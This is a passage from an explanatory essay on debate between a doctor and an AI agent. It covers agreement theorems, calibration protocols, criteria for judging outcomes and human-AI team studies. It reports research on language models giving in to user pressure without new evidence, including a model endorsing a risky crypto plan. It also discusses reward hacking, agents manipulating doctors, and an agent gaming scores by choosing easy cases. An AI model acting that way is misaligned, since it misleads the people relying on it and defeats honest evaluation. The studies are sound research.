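At turn 3 the agent only repeats itself, but this leads the doctor to change position. The repetition is informative because the agent had taken the doctor's 1/2 into account. If the patient had been type 4, the agent would have inferred that from the 1/2 and said that infection was certain.

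Each side revises its estimate by inferring what the other might have observed, not by bargaining. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper of that name, draws the same contrast with haggling. Splitting the difference between 1/3 and 1/2 would give 5/12, which no combination of their evidence supports. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, the number of steps is smaller than the number of groups one side can distinguish plus the number the other can, so this exchange takes fewer than six steps.

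Both sides end up more accurate on average. Across all nine types, the mean squared error is 0.148 for the agent's first estimate, 0.111 for the estimate the doctor would give alone, and 0.074 for the estimate they agree on.

Changing one's mind can still make an estimate less accurate for an individual patient. If the patient had been type 3, and so had an infection, the conversation would have gone the same way and the doctor would still have moved from 1/2 to 1/3. Bonanno and Nehring (1997) give a similar example in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey with the same title as Aumann's paper. Two scientists give a proposition a 75% chance, run different experiments and arrive at 86% and 71%. After exchanging estimates they agree on 78%, but the proposition is false, so their initial 75% was closer to the truth. The doctor and the agent therefore can't judge a change of mind by one patient's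 outcome.

### Agreement is not pooled knowledge

In the nine-type example, the two sides end with the same estimate they would have reached by sharing everything they knew, but this does not always happen.

Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when one of two signs is present without the other. Each sign occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. The agent learns from the record whether one sign is present, and the doctor learns about the other from the examination. Whatever the agent finds, the chance of disease is still 1/2, because the doctor's sign is equally likely to be present or absent. The same is true for the doctor. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, and exchanging more probabilities would tell them nothing new. If either had said whether their sign was present, the other would have known whether the patient had the disease.

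*We Can't Disagree Forever* reports that such complete failures are rare in theory. If the agent's sign occurred in 51% of patients instead of 50%, the doctor would say 49% after finding the other sign and 51% after not finding it, so the agent could work out what the doctor had found. But the agent would have to know exactly how the doctor arrived at the percentage, and the doctor would have to state it exactly, because "about even" could mean either 49% or 51%.

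An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example from Aumann, two people try to predict a coin of unknown bias after each has tossed it privately. A single head justifies an estimate of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and a single tail justifies 1/3. If both know that each had only one toss, they will agree on 1/2. But 33 heads in 100 tosses also justify an estimate of 1/3. If the second person has that much evidence, pooling it with the first person's single toss gives 34%, so the first person should change their estimate far more than the second. Likewise, a doctor who has seen two similar patients and a model that has learned from 2,000 could state their estimates with equal precision.

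Evidence may also overlap, and two sides that already agree can still gain by finding out whether it does. In an example adapted from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a laboratory tests two samples from a patient who has a 50% chance of infection, and each test is right 90% of the time. The doctor and the agent have each seen one positive result, so both say 90%. If neither knows which result the other saw, and they are equally likely to have seen the same result or different ones, each should move up to 94% on hearing the other's estimate. If they then say which sample they mean, their estimate should return to 90% if the sample was the same and rise to 99% if the samples were different.

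In all these cases, briefly describing the evidence achieves what a long exchange of numbers does badly or not at all. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an essay on the theorem, makes the same point about people. To learn from a bare estimate, a listener must know exactly what the speaker could have observed, and a single mistake in the chain of inference invalidates every step after it, so it is easier for the speaker to say what they saw. This is the best theoretical argument for a human-AI debate in which the doctor and the agent exchange reasons rather than percentages.

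### A condition that real parties could meet

No doctor is an ideal reasoner with a prior over every possible patient. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results from a much weaker assumption, which concerns only the two parties' track records.

The assumption, conversation calibration, is a stricter form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of infection are infected. Conversation calibration also requires this match for each value of the other side's last statement. For example, among patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the agent then replied 60%, 60% must be infected. The same must hold for every pair of statements in every round.

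In symbols, let yᵗ be 1 if patient t has an infection and 0 otherwise, and let pₖᵗ be the estimate stated about that patient in round k. The speaker in round k is conversation-calibrated if, for every pair of values v and v′,

Σ 1[pₖᵗ = v] · 1[pₖ₋₁ᵗ = v′] · (pₖᵗ − yᵗ) = 0,

where the sum covers all patients whose conversation reached round k. Each bracket marked 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum picks out the patients with that pair of statements and adds up the errors. In practice, Collina and colleagues group nearby values together and allow small errors.

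In the protocol, the model sees each new patient's record while the doctor sees the patient. They take turns stating estimates, starting with the model, until two successive estimates are within a tolerance ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome and go on to the next patient. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a conversation might run 70%, 30%, 55%, 48%, 50% and then stop.

Take 100 patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the agent replied 60%. If the agent is conversation-calibrated, 60 of them have an infection. The mean squared errors are

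doctor's 30%: 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33
agent's 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The error has fallen by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the two statements. The same holds for any pair of values, so whenever a conversation-calibrated speaker replies with a different number, the error falls by the square of the difference, on average over such patients. When the doctor replies in turn, the doctor's new estimate improves on the agent's in the same way.

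This also limits how long they can go on disagreeing. Suppose more than a share δ of conversations are still unresolved after some round. In each of those, the last two statements differed by more than ε, so the round reduced the mean squared error over all patients by more than ε²δ. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most

1/(ε²δ)

such rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, all but a tenth of conversations end within 1,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and a pessimistic one. A calibrated first estimate has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, which brings the limit down to 250, and most conversations should end much sooner because large disagreements remove error quickly.

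The doctor may prefer to say "wait" than to state a percentage. In a second version of the protocol, the two sides exchange only recommended actions, and they agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. Each side's forecasts must now be right on average for every pair of recommendations. The limit becomes

1/(εδ),

or 100 rounds at the same settings. It is lower because an unresolved round now brings a gain in proportion to ε instead of ε². The two figures don't measure the same thing, however, since a tenth of the scale of benefit may matter far more to a patient than ten percentage points of probability.

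### Getting more out of agreement

An agent can be conversation-calibrated and still be useless. If the doctor is calibrated and the agent repeats what the doctor says, the agent's statements will match the frequencies too. The two will agree at once, and the doctor will learn nothing from the agent's second statement.

A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), deals with this problem by also requiring each side to make good use of its own evidence. For every pair of successive statements, the speaker's estimates must be at least as accurate as those of any rule, from a chosen class, that uses only the speaker's evidence. An agent that copied the doctor would fail this test if a simple rule based on the patient's record could have improved on the doctor's estimate.

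They then ask when the final predictions are as good as if the two sides had pooled their evidence. Their condition is that whenever some rule using both sides' evidence does better than always predicting the average, some rule using only one side's evidence must also do better, even if only slightly. The disease with two signs doesn't meet this condition, because the signs predict it perfectly together but neither helps alone.

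Points scores are one class of rules that meets the condition. For example, a score might start from a 10% baseline chance of infection, then add 30 points for a certain laboratory value and 20 for a rigid abdomen. Collina and colleagues show that two ideal reasoners who share a prior and reach agreement will be at least as accurate as the best such score using both sides' evidence, whatever the prior. This guarantee is useful because much medical evidence roughly adds up, but it doesn't cover what a points score can't express, as when a high white cell count means little because the patient takes steroids. When one side's finding changes the meaning of the other's, the doctor and the agent should say so in words.

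### The cost of agreeing

The limits of 1,000 and 100 rounds cover only the number of messages, but calibrating the model also requires many patients. Collina and colleagues give a procedure that turns any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one, and the number of patients that suffices for their guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³). At ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion, apart from a constant factor. A model may become well enough calibrated with far fewer patients, but the theorem does not guarantee this to a hospital.

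For ideal reasoners, computation is a bigger obstacle to agreement than communication. Collina and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two such reasoners can bring their estimates within ε of each other in about 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the subject. But his method for carrying out the reasoning needs a number of steps that grows faster than exponentially as ε shrinks.

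Reaching agreement also takes more communication when there is more to agree about. In 2025, Aran Nayebi analysed a setting in which several agents, some of them human, must come close to agreement on many objectives at once. He proved that the communication required has a lower limit that grows with the number of agents and objectives, and that no amount of intelligence or computing power can remove this limit. He concludes that people have to narrow down or rank the objectives first. For the doctor and the agent, this is a reason to argue about whether to treat this patient today rather than try to settle all their differences.

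### Whether people and language models meet the condition

The model's side is easier to arrange than the human's. The procedure of Collina and colleagues works with any model and any conversation partner, as long as it receives the true outcomes afterwards. Its guarantee applies to the number the predictive model produces. If a language model between the predictive model and the human writes "I'd now say 55%", the guarantee doesn't hold unless someone has calibrated that number too.

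Nothing comparable exists for the doctor. Even a doctor whose forecasts are well calibrated in the ordinary sense may not be conversation-calibrated. Suppose the doctor gives some patients a 30% chance of infection, and 30% of them turn out to have one. Among the patients in that group to whom the agent had already given a 70% chance, 50% might be infected. The doctor's estimate is right for the group overall, but in these cases the doctor gave too little weight to what the agent said. Tests of how well people or models forecast alone therefore can't show whether they are conversation-calibrated.

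A hospital could check its own records. If it rounds estimates to the nearest of ten values, there are 100 possible pairs of statements, so getting 50 patients for each pair would take 5,000 conversations for each round, spread evenly over the pairs. Even then, the observed frequency for a pair would typically be off by about 7 percentage points through chance alone. Recommendations are much easier to check. With only "treat" and "wait" there are four pairs, so 200 evenly spread conversations would give 50 patients for each.

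Such a check would detect both an agent that gives in to the doctor and one that refuses to change its estimate. Suppose the agent first said 70%, the doctor replied 30%, and half of such patients have an infection. The agent that gives in will now say 30%, and the one that refuses to change will repeat 70%. Both estimates are 20 points off, so each has a mean squared error 0.04 higher than an estimate of 50% would have.

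### Giving in

In language models, the better-documented fault is giving in. Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun's 2023 study, *Can ChatGPT Defend Its Belief in Truth?*, took reasoning problems that ChatGPT could solve and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer. In a significant share of cases, the model abandoned its correct solution, often in response to absurd arguments. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the study showed that a model can be able to find the right answer without being able to defend it.

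Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, tested later models on questions more open to dispute. They wrote 198 short conversations about health, money, civic life and other subjects. In each, a user asks for guidance while expressing an opinion. After the model replies, the user insists or shows displeasure without offering new evidence or argument. In one illustration, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user says "You're being too cautious", and the model endorses the plan.

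| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 198 | 100 |
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions judged to be capitulation | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Revisions judged to be principled | 18.4% | 11.2% |

The human coders called a revision principled if the model changed its position because of new evidence, a new argument or a value not yet considered, and capitulation if it was only responding to the user's pressure. They called the remaining revisions mixed. The models held firm more often when the user's claim could be checked against facts, and gave way most often on personal and professional matters. If that pattern holds in a hospital, the agent would be more likely to stand by a laboratory value than by its view that a patient would cope badly at home.

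The study is small, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote all the prompts, and newer models have since replaced the two they tested. The split between principled revision and capitulation also depends on the coding rules, which required coders to label a revision as capitulation when the reason for it was unclear. That rule would tend to make the capitulation figures too high, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds. The first row of percentages doesn't depend on the rule, and it is still striking because the users had given the models no new reason to change their answers.

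Training on people's ratings is part of the cause, because it makes models sycophantic. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others, who found that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

They argue more broadly that AI systems should bring disagreement into the open. A model that adapts to each user can seem to represent many points of view because it expresses all of them across its conversations, but each user hears only their own. They argue that a model should state the limits of the view it is giving, point out when the user's opinion conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable opinions, and change its position only for reasons. They also admit that people will differ over what counts as a reason. This difficulty is greatest for questions of value. It is smaller in the infection case, where the doctor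 and the agent can usually tell whether a remark contains a new fact about the patient.

An agent should sometimes change its estimate because a doctor insists. In the nine-type example, the doctor was right to change an estimate when the agent merely repeated 1/3, because the agent would have said something else if the patient had been type 4. A doctor who still says 30% after considering the agent's argument may be providing the same kind of evidence. Suppose that, after hearing the argument, this doctor stands firm in 80% of the cases where waiting is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. If the agent gave treatment a 60% chance of being right and the doctor stands firm, the agent should lower that chance to 43%. If the doctor stands firm equally often in both kinds of case, the agent should keep its estimate. The agent can learn how often a doctor stands firm in each kind of case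 only from a record of past disagreements and their outcomes.

### Digging in

Training an agent never to change its answer would stop it from giving in when it is right, but would also stop it from correcting its mistakes. Suppose an agent and a doctor disagree over whether to treat in 100 cases, and the agent is right in 60 and the doctor in 40. An agent that always yields ends up right in 40 cases, and one that never does ends up right in 60. An agent that yields in 30 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, and in only 10 of the 60 where it is right, ends up right in 80. A test that counted only how often an agent changed its answer under pressure would give the top score to an agent that never did, so a useful test has to include correct objections.

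People also refuse to change their minds, often because they give more weight to evidence that supports what they already believe. This is hard to prove in a particular case, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two ideal reasoners can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In one of their examples, the first speaker says 75% three times, and the second says 25% twice before switching to 75%. Each repetition rules out some possibilities, as the agent's second estimate of 1/3 did.

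They also prove, more generally, that almost any finite sequence of estimates, however erratic, could be the beginning of a conversation between two ideal reasoners with a common prior. Someone who sees only the estimates therefore can't tell whether the doctor was being stubborn. The reasons given for the estimates provide more evidence. If the agent reports that a repeat test on a fresh sample was normal, and the doctor accepts the result and agrees that it matters but still says exactly 30%, the doctor should explain to the agent why the estimate hasn't changed.

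The theorem has one exception. If either side says 0% or 100%, the other must agree immediately, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof. If it doesn't, at least one side is not reasoning correctly. A doctor or an agent should therefore not claim to be certain unless they can produce something close to a proof, because claiming certainty leaves the other side no rational way to continue the argument.

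## Criteria for judging the result

The doctor and the agent can agree after a debate without knowing whether it improved the decision. Li's fourth requirement, clear criteria for the outcome, addresses this problem. Measuring the outcome can show when debates aren't working, though it can't by itself improve a decision. Li doesn't specify the criteria. When he checks Irving's experiment with handwritten digits against this requirement, he notes only that the judges have the intuitive knowledge to judge accurately, without saying what standard they apply.

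The doctor and the agent share a criterion for scoring one patient's options, such as survival at thirty days. The hospital also needs a criterion for judging whether debates are worth holding, such as whether they lead to more correct decisions than the doctor makes alone. It has to apply the second criterion to many patients, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly.

### Why the criterion comes first

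People who choose a criterion after they know the candidates may choose one that suits the candidate they already prefer. *Constructed Criteria*, an article on job discrimination, reports three studies in which people assigned male and female applicants to stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

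A doctor could, without noticing, choose a criterion after the fact that favours their own decision. Suppose the doctor overrules the agent and waits, and the patient survives but returns to hospital a week later. If nobody fixed the criterion beforehand, the doctor can claim to have been right because the patient survived, and the agent's developer can claim the same because the patient was readmitted.

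Choosing the measure afterwards also makes it easy to mistake chance for success. Suppose debating has no effect, and a hospital compares debated and undebated cases on five unrelated measures. Each measure has a 50% chance of favouring debate, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

### Eight criteria applied to the same cases

Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions about whether to treat or wait, and debates with an agent whenever they disagree. The doctor is initially right in 60 cases. During debate, the doctor corrects 18 wrong answers but abandons 8 right ones, and so ends up right in 70. The agent alone would be right in 75. If their errors are independent and the agent never changes its answer, the cases divide as follows.

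| Before the debate | Cases | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 |
| Only the doctor right | 15 | 7 |
| Only the agent right | 30 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

Whether the debates succeeded depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | How often both sides end with the same answer | 81 cases, up from 55 |
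| Audience persuaded | How often the agent changes the doctor's mind | 26 of 45 disagreements |
| Accuracy against ground truth | How often the final decision is right | 70% |
| Improvement over the human alone | Final accuracy minus the doctor's initial accuracy | 10 points better |
| Complementary performance | Whether the result beats both the doctor and the agent | No, 5 points below the agent |
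| Appropriate reliance | How often the doctor follows the agent when only it is right, and overrules it when only the doctor is right | 18 of 30, and 7 of 15 |
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match frequencies | Unknown without stated probabilities |
| Quality of process | Whether each side disclosed its reasons, checked facts and answered objections | Unknown without a record of the debates |

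The debates helped the doctor, but the hospital would have done better to follow the agent every time. Judging the debates by agreement or persuasion makes them look better than they were. In the invented table, 18 of the 81 answers the two sides agreed on were wrong, and 8 of the 26 changes of mind did harm. Campagner et al. (2026) found a similar gap between agreement and quality in four areas of medicine, including X-rays and MRI scans. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases (the match with the table is a coincidence), but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely.

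*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementary performance by comparing errors on the same set of cases. The human-AI team achieves it if

team's error < min(human's error, AI's error).

Here that would require 30 to be less than 25. The definition allows only yes or no, so a team passes whether it beats the agent by one case or ten. The definition also isn't always the right test. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the agent can't be used alone, and the 10-point improvement matters more.

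The doctor could hardly tell the agent's good arguments from its bad ones, which helps explain what went wrong. The agent won the doctor over in 60% of the cases where only the agent was right, and in 53% of those where only the doctor was right. Higher accuracy doesn't prove better reliance, because a doctor who always gave in would have been right in 75 cases without distinguishing good arguments from bad at all. A doctor who always picked the right side would have been right in 90.

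A hundred cases are also too few to show reliably whether the doctor's final answers are more or less accurate than the agent's. The two differ in 19 cases, of which the agent is right in 12 and the doctor in 7. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 36% of the time. The hospital would need about 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

### When only confidence changes

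Accuracy doesn't register a debate that leaves the choice alone but makes the doctor more or less sure of it. The Brier score does. For N predictions, it is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the mean squared error of the last section, applied to the probability of a yes-or-no event. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

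Suppose a doctor gives each of ten patients a 60% chance of infection and treats anyone above 50%. Debate raises the estimate to 90% for all ten. The doctor treats them all either way, so accuracy doesn't change. If nine of the ten have an infection, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.09. If only six do, it worsens from 0.24 to 0.33, because the doctor was well calibrated before the debate and overconfident after it. The score improves only if more than 75% of the patients are infected. This matters to patients because a doctor who is 90% sure is less likely to order another test or stop an antibiotic that isn't working.

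The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A doctor who believes that the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Calibration alone is easier to achieve. If 20% of all patients have an infection, a doctor who says 20% about everyone is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A doctor who correctly gives half of them 5% and the other half 35% is also perfectly calibrated but scores about 0.14, because those estimates separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

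### How often people and AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human and the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

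The results behind this average differ greatly. The combination did better than either side alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks, and two of them show this pattern.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
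| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, which is discouraging if one expects reasons to help. But in over 95% of the systems they studied, a person received the AI's input and then decided, so the results mostly concern advice. They show that complementary performance is hard to achieve but leave open whether debate can achieve it.

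*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, an early sign that the shortfall might be shrinking. A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the shortfall again. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better side by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

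Only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to that second comparison, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. An experiment on debate that omits this test can't reveal the problem in the 100-case table. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers treat that as an idea to test in future experiments, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. AI agents also extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

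Some human-AI teams outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after a language model had revised a standard algorithm's recommendation. They scored an average of 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alone. The "human alone" group also received the algorithm's recommendation, which makes the result more impressive.

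Comparing a team's score with the higher of its two members' individual scores is slightly unfair to the team. If a doctor and an agent are each right 70% of the time and a hospital tests both on 50 cases, the higher of their two scores will average about 74%, because one of them will have been luckier. The hospital can avoid this by using earlier cases to decide which of the two to compare the team with.

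### Trust in place of reliance

Asking doctors whether they trust the agent is easier than finding out whether they follow it at the right times. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and write that research on human-AI decisions has primarily measured trust. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Many of the other 707 results were reviews, theoretical papers or otherwise outside the scope, so they were not all studies that measured trust instead. Raees and Papangelis also excluded several experiments that measured only such things as accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Of the 22 studies they kept, 20 also used participants' own ratings, most often of their confidence.

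Trust is a poor substitute for decision quality because it can rise for reasons unrelated to the merits of the advice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, 2026) describes a "fluency trap" that often increases trust without improving decisions. Doctors might rate an agent highly because it writes well or agrees with them.

Even the objective measures differ. About half of the 22 studies counted every wrong answer that a person shared with the AI as over-reliance. By that count, the doctor in the 100-case example over-relies on 18 of the agent's 25 wrong answers, or 72%. But the doctor had already given 10 of those 18 answers before the debate, so the agent can't have caused them. Nearly all the other studies used a method by Schemmer and colleagues that excludes such cases, which gives the two fractions in the table, 18 of 30 and 7 of 15. That method requires a record of the doctor's answer before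 the debate, so the doctor has another reason to write it down.

A measure of over-reliance can also mislead on its own. In *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), 400 people answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Three changes to the advice, meant to help people use it better, reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen if people become warier of good advice as well as bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

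### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

When a 50-year-old patient decides whether to take a drug to prevent heart attacks, it may take twenty years to find out whether the decision was right. By then the hospital will have replaced the agent many times, so the result will apply to a system that no longer exists. The doctor and the agent can instead predict events the hospital can score sooner, such as how far the patient's cholesterol will fall in three months and whether the drug will cause muscle pain. Lower cholesterol is a useful criterion only to the extent that it leads to fewer heart attacks. Research offers little help with long delays. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and measure effects immediately.

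The result is also hard to judge when the hospital sees only the outcome of the option the doctor chose. If the doctor treats a patient who then recovers, nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment can solve part of it.

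Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 2,000 patients either to a doctor who decides alone or to one who first debates the agent. An error means treating someone who would have recovered without treatment, or holding off on treating someone who then deteriorates.

| Per 1,000 patients | Doctor alone | Doctor after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Waited, and the patient recovered | 540 | 595 |
| Waited, and the patient deteriorated | 60 | 55 |
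| Treated | 400 | 350 |

Let R be the unknown number per 1,000 who would recover without treatment. Random assignment makes R about the same in both groups. The doctor alone waited with 540 of these patients, so must have treated the other R − 540 unnecessarily. Adding the 60 who deteriorated gives

doctor alone: (R − 540) + 60 = R − 480 errors
doctor after debate: (R − 595) + 55 = R − 540 errors.

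The debates prevented 60 errors per 1,000 patients, whatever R is. The hospital doesn't know either error rate, because both depend on R. The rates are 22% and 16% if R is 700, and 32% and 26% if R is 800. For the agent alone, the method gives only a range of possible differences. The method also assumes that the debate affects patients only through the doctor's decision, which would be false if, for example, patients who heard about the debate took better care of themselves.

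Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. At randomly selected hearings, the judge received a recommendation based on an algorithm's risk scores. This raised agreement with the recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, so a rise in agreement alone does not show that decisions have improved.

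Some decisions have no correct answer that later events could reveal. In the earlier chemotherapy example, doctor and patient agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much a month of illness was worth. A hospital can still check the factual parts, such as how many good months patients like this one have, and whether the decision follows from the patient's own values. The patient's weighting favored going without chemotherapy, so if a debate on those facts ends in chemotherapy and the patient hasn't changed that weighting, something has gone wrong.

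If the weighting did change, the main criterion is the quality of the process. The patient may have learned what a month of illness would be like, or may just have given in to a persistent agent. A reviewer could ask the patient to explain the change and to state the case for the option they rejected. Asking months later whether the patient still endorses the decision also helps, but people may come to approve of whatever they chose, and they never experience the alternative. Raees and Papangelis note that answers from generative AI often have no fixed ground truth, and that researchers have done little to develop measures of reliance for such cases.

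### Who should judge

The doctor and the agent know most about their debate but are poorly placed to judge it. The doctor may want to have been right, and a sycophantic agent will approve of whatever the doctor does. People also misjudge the help they get. De Jong cites work by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy.

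Someone outside the debate has less to defend, but usually knows less than either side and may reward the better speaker. The next section describes experiments on judged debate that test how serious these problems are.

A panel of specialists can average out its members' individual quirks, but not mistakes they share. The panel's own errors also limit what the hospital can measure. If the panel is right in 90% of cases, a debate that always reached the right answer would score only 90%. An agent trained on the same specialists' past decisions may have learned some of their mistakes, which the panel would then mark as correct.

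The later outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the debate, but it reflects luck as well as judgement, and people find it hard to allow for the luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions after learning how they had turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of these experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision to operate about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it had failed. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that the outcome should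 not count. Anyone who judged the decision only by whether the patient survived would call it wrong in 8% of cases, even though it was the same decision every time.

These weaknesses differ enough that a hospital can divide the work of judging. It can score the estimates against outcomes averaged over many patients. A panel that doesn't know how the patients fared can review the reasoning, and patients can judge whether the decisions respected their values.

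### When the criterion becomes the target

One objection to any measurable criterion is that people and agents will learn to satisfy it at the expense of the real aim. Li calls this problem "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning, where a program earns the highest reward in a way that people did not expect. Sycophancy can arise this way, and an agent rewarded for changing the doctor's mind could learn to manipulate the doctor. If the criterion is survival at thirty days, a hospital might favour treatments that only postpone deaths to the second month. The Brier score rewards honesty about any given patient, but an agent that can choose which patients to debate could still improve its score by choosing those with obvious diagnoses.

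Using several criteria makes them harder to game. An agent that gives in to the doctor will raise agreement, but it will also leave the doctor wrong more often in cases where only the agent was right. A delayed check, such as a count of survivors at six months, would expose treatments that only postpone death, and developers can't easily train an agent to pass a check whose results arrive after training ends. Li also describes methods in which a program treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the goal.

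A treatment that causes constant pain could still do well on survival, readmission and cost. Adding more criteria also gives people more to choose from afterwards, which is how five measures produced a 97% chance of apparent success. The hospital therefore has to choose in advance which criterion will decide the result and use the others as warnings. It might continue the debates if they raise accuracy at least five points above the doctor's alone, but stop to investigate if fewer patients survive to six months or if doctors become less likely to overrule the agent when it is wrong.

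## Experiments with people who argue with an AI or judge AI debates

In some experiments on debate, a person argues with an AI and then decides, as the doctor does. In others, a person judges a debate between two AIs. The first kind is closer to human-AI debate, but the second has tested more directly whether argument leads people to the truth.

### Arguing over university applicants

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the debate Li has in mind. The 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate programme, predicted whether a university would accept or reject invented applicants. Each applicant's profile was paired with a decision that counted as the correct answer.

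The AI debater combined two programs. A simple statistical model estimated the applicant's chance of admission and how many percentage points each part of the profile, such as grades or recommendation letters, added or subtracted. GPT-3.5, a language model, handled the conversation. Before seeing any of the AI's estimates, participants set a slider for each part of the profile to show how much they thought it should count. The screen then showed both sets of weights side by side, and the AI pointed out large differences. Participants could argue about any of the weights, and both sides could revise theirs.

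The AI revised each weight by a formula:

new weight = [(1 − U) × AI's weight + S × person's weight] / (1 − U + S).

U is the AI's uncertainty about its prediction and S is the strength of the person's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points and the person thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, both views count equally and the AI revises its estimate to +4. If S is only 0.2, the AI lowers its estimate only to +8.5.

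This splits the difference, which ideal reasoners would not do. The language model scored each argument on nine qualities, including clarity, evidence and logic, so a well-made argument could move the AI just as far whether it supported the right weight or the wrong one. The AI also could not move past the person's weight, even if the person mentioned a fact that mattered more than they realised.

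The statistical model was correct for 80% of the applicants in its test set. Ma and colleagues chose four cases on which the AI and people were each right only about half the time, because they thought debate might be unnecessary when one side already does well. One group debated with the AI. A second group made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and weights but could not reply. A third group decided alone.

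| | AI's prediction with explanation | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The debate group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw an explanation, but not significantly more accurate than people who decided alone. Its whole advantage came from cases in which the AI was wrong. On the typical decision, debaters moved only 8.5% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, compared with 54% in the explanation group. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by stopping people from following an AI that was no more accurate than chance on these cases.

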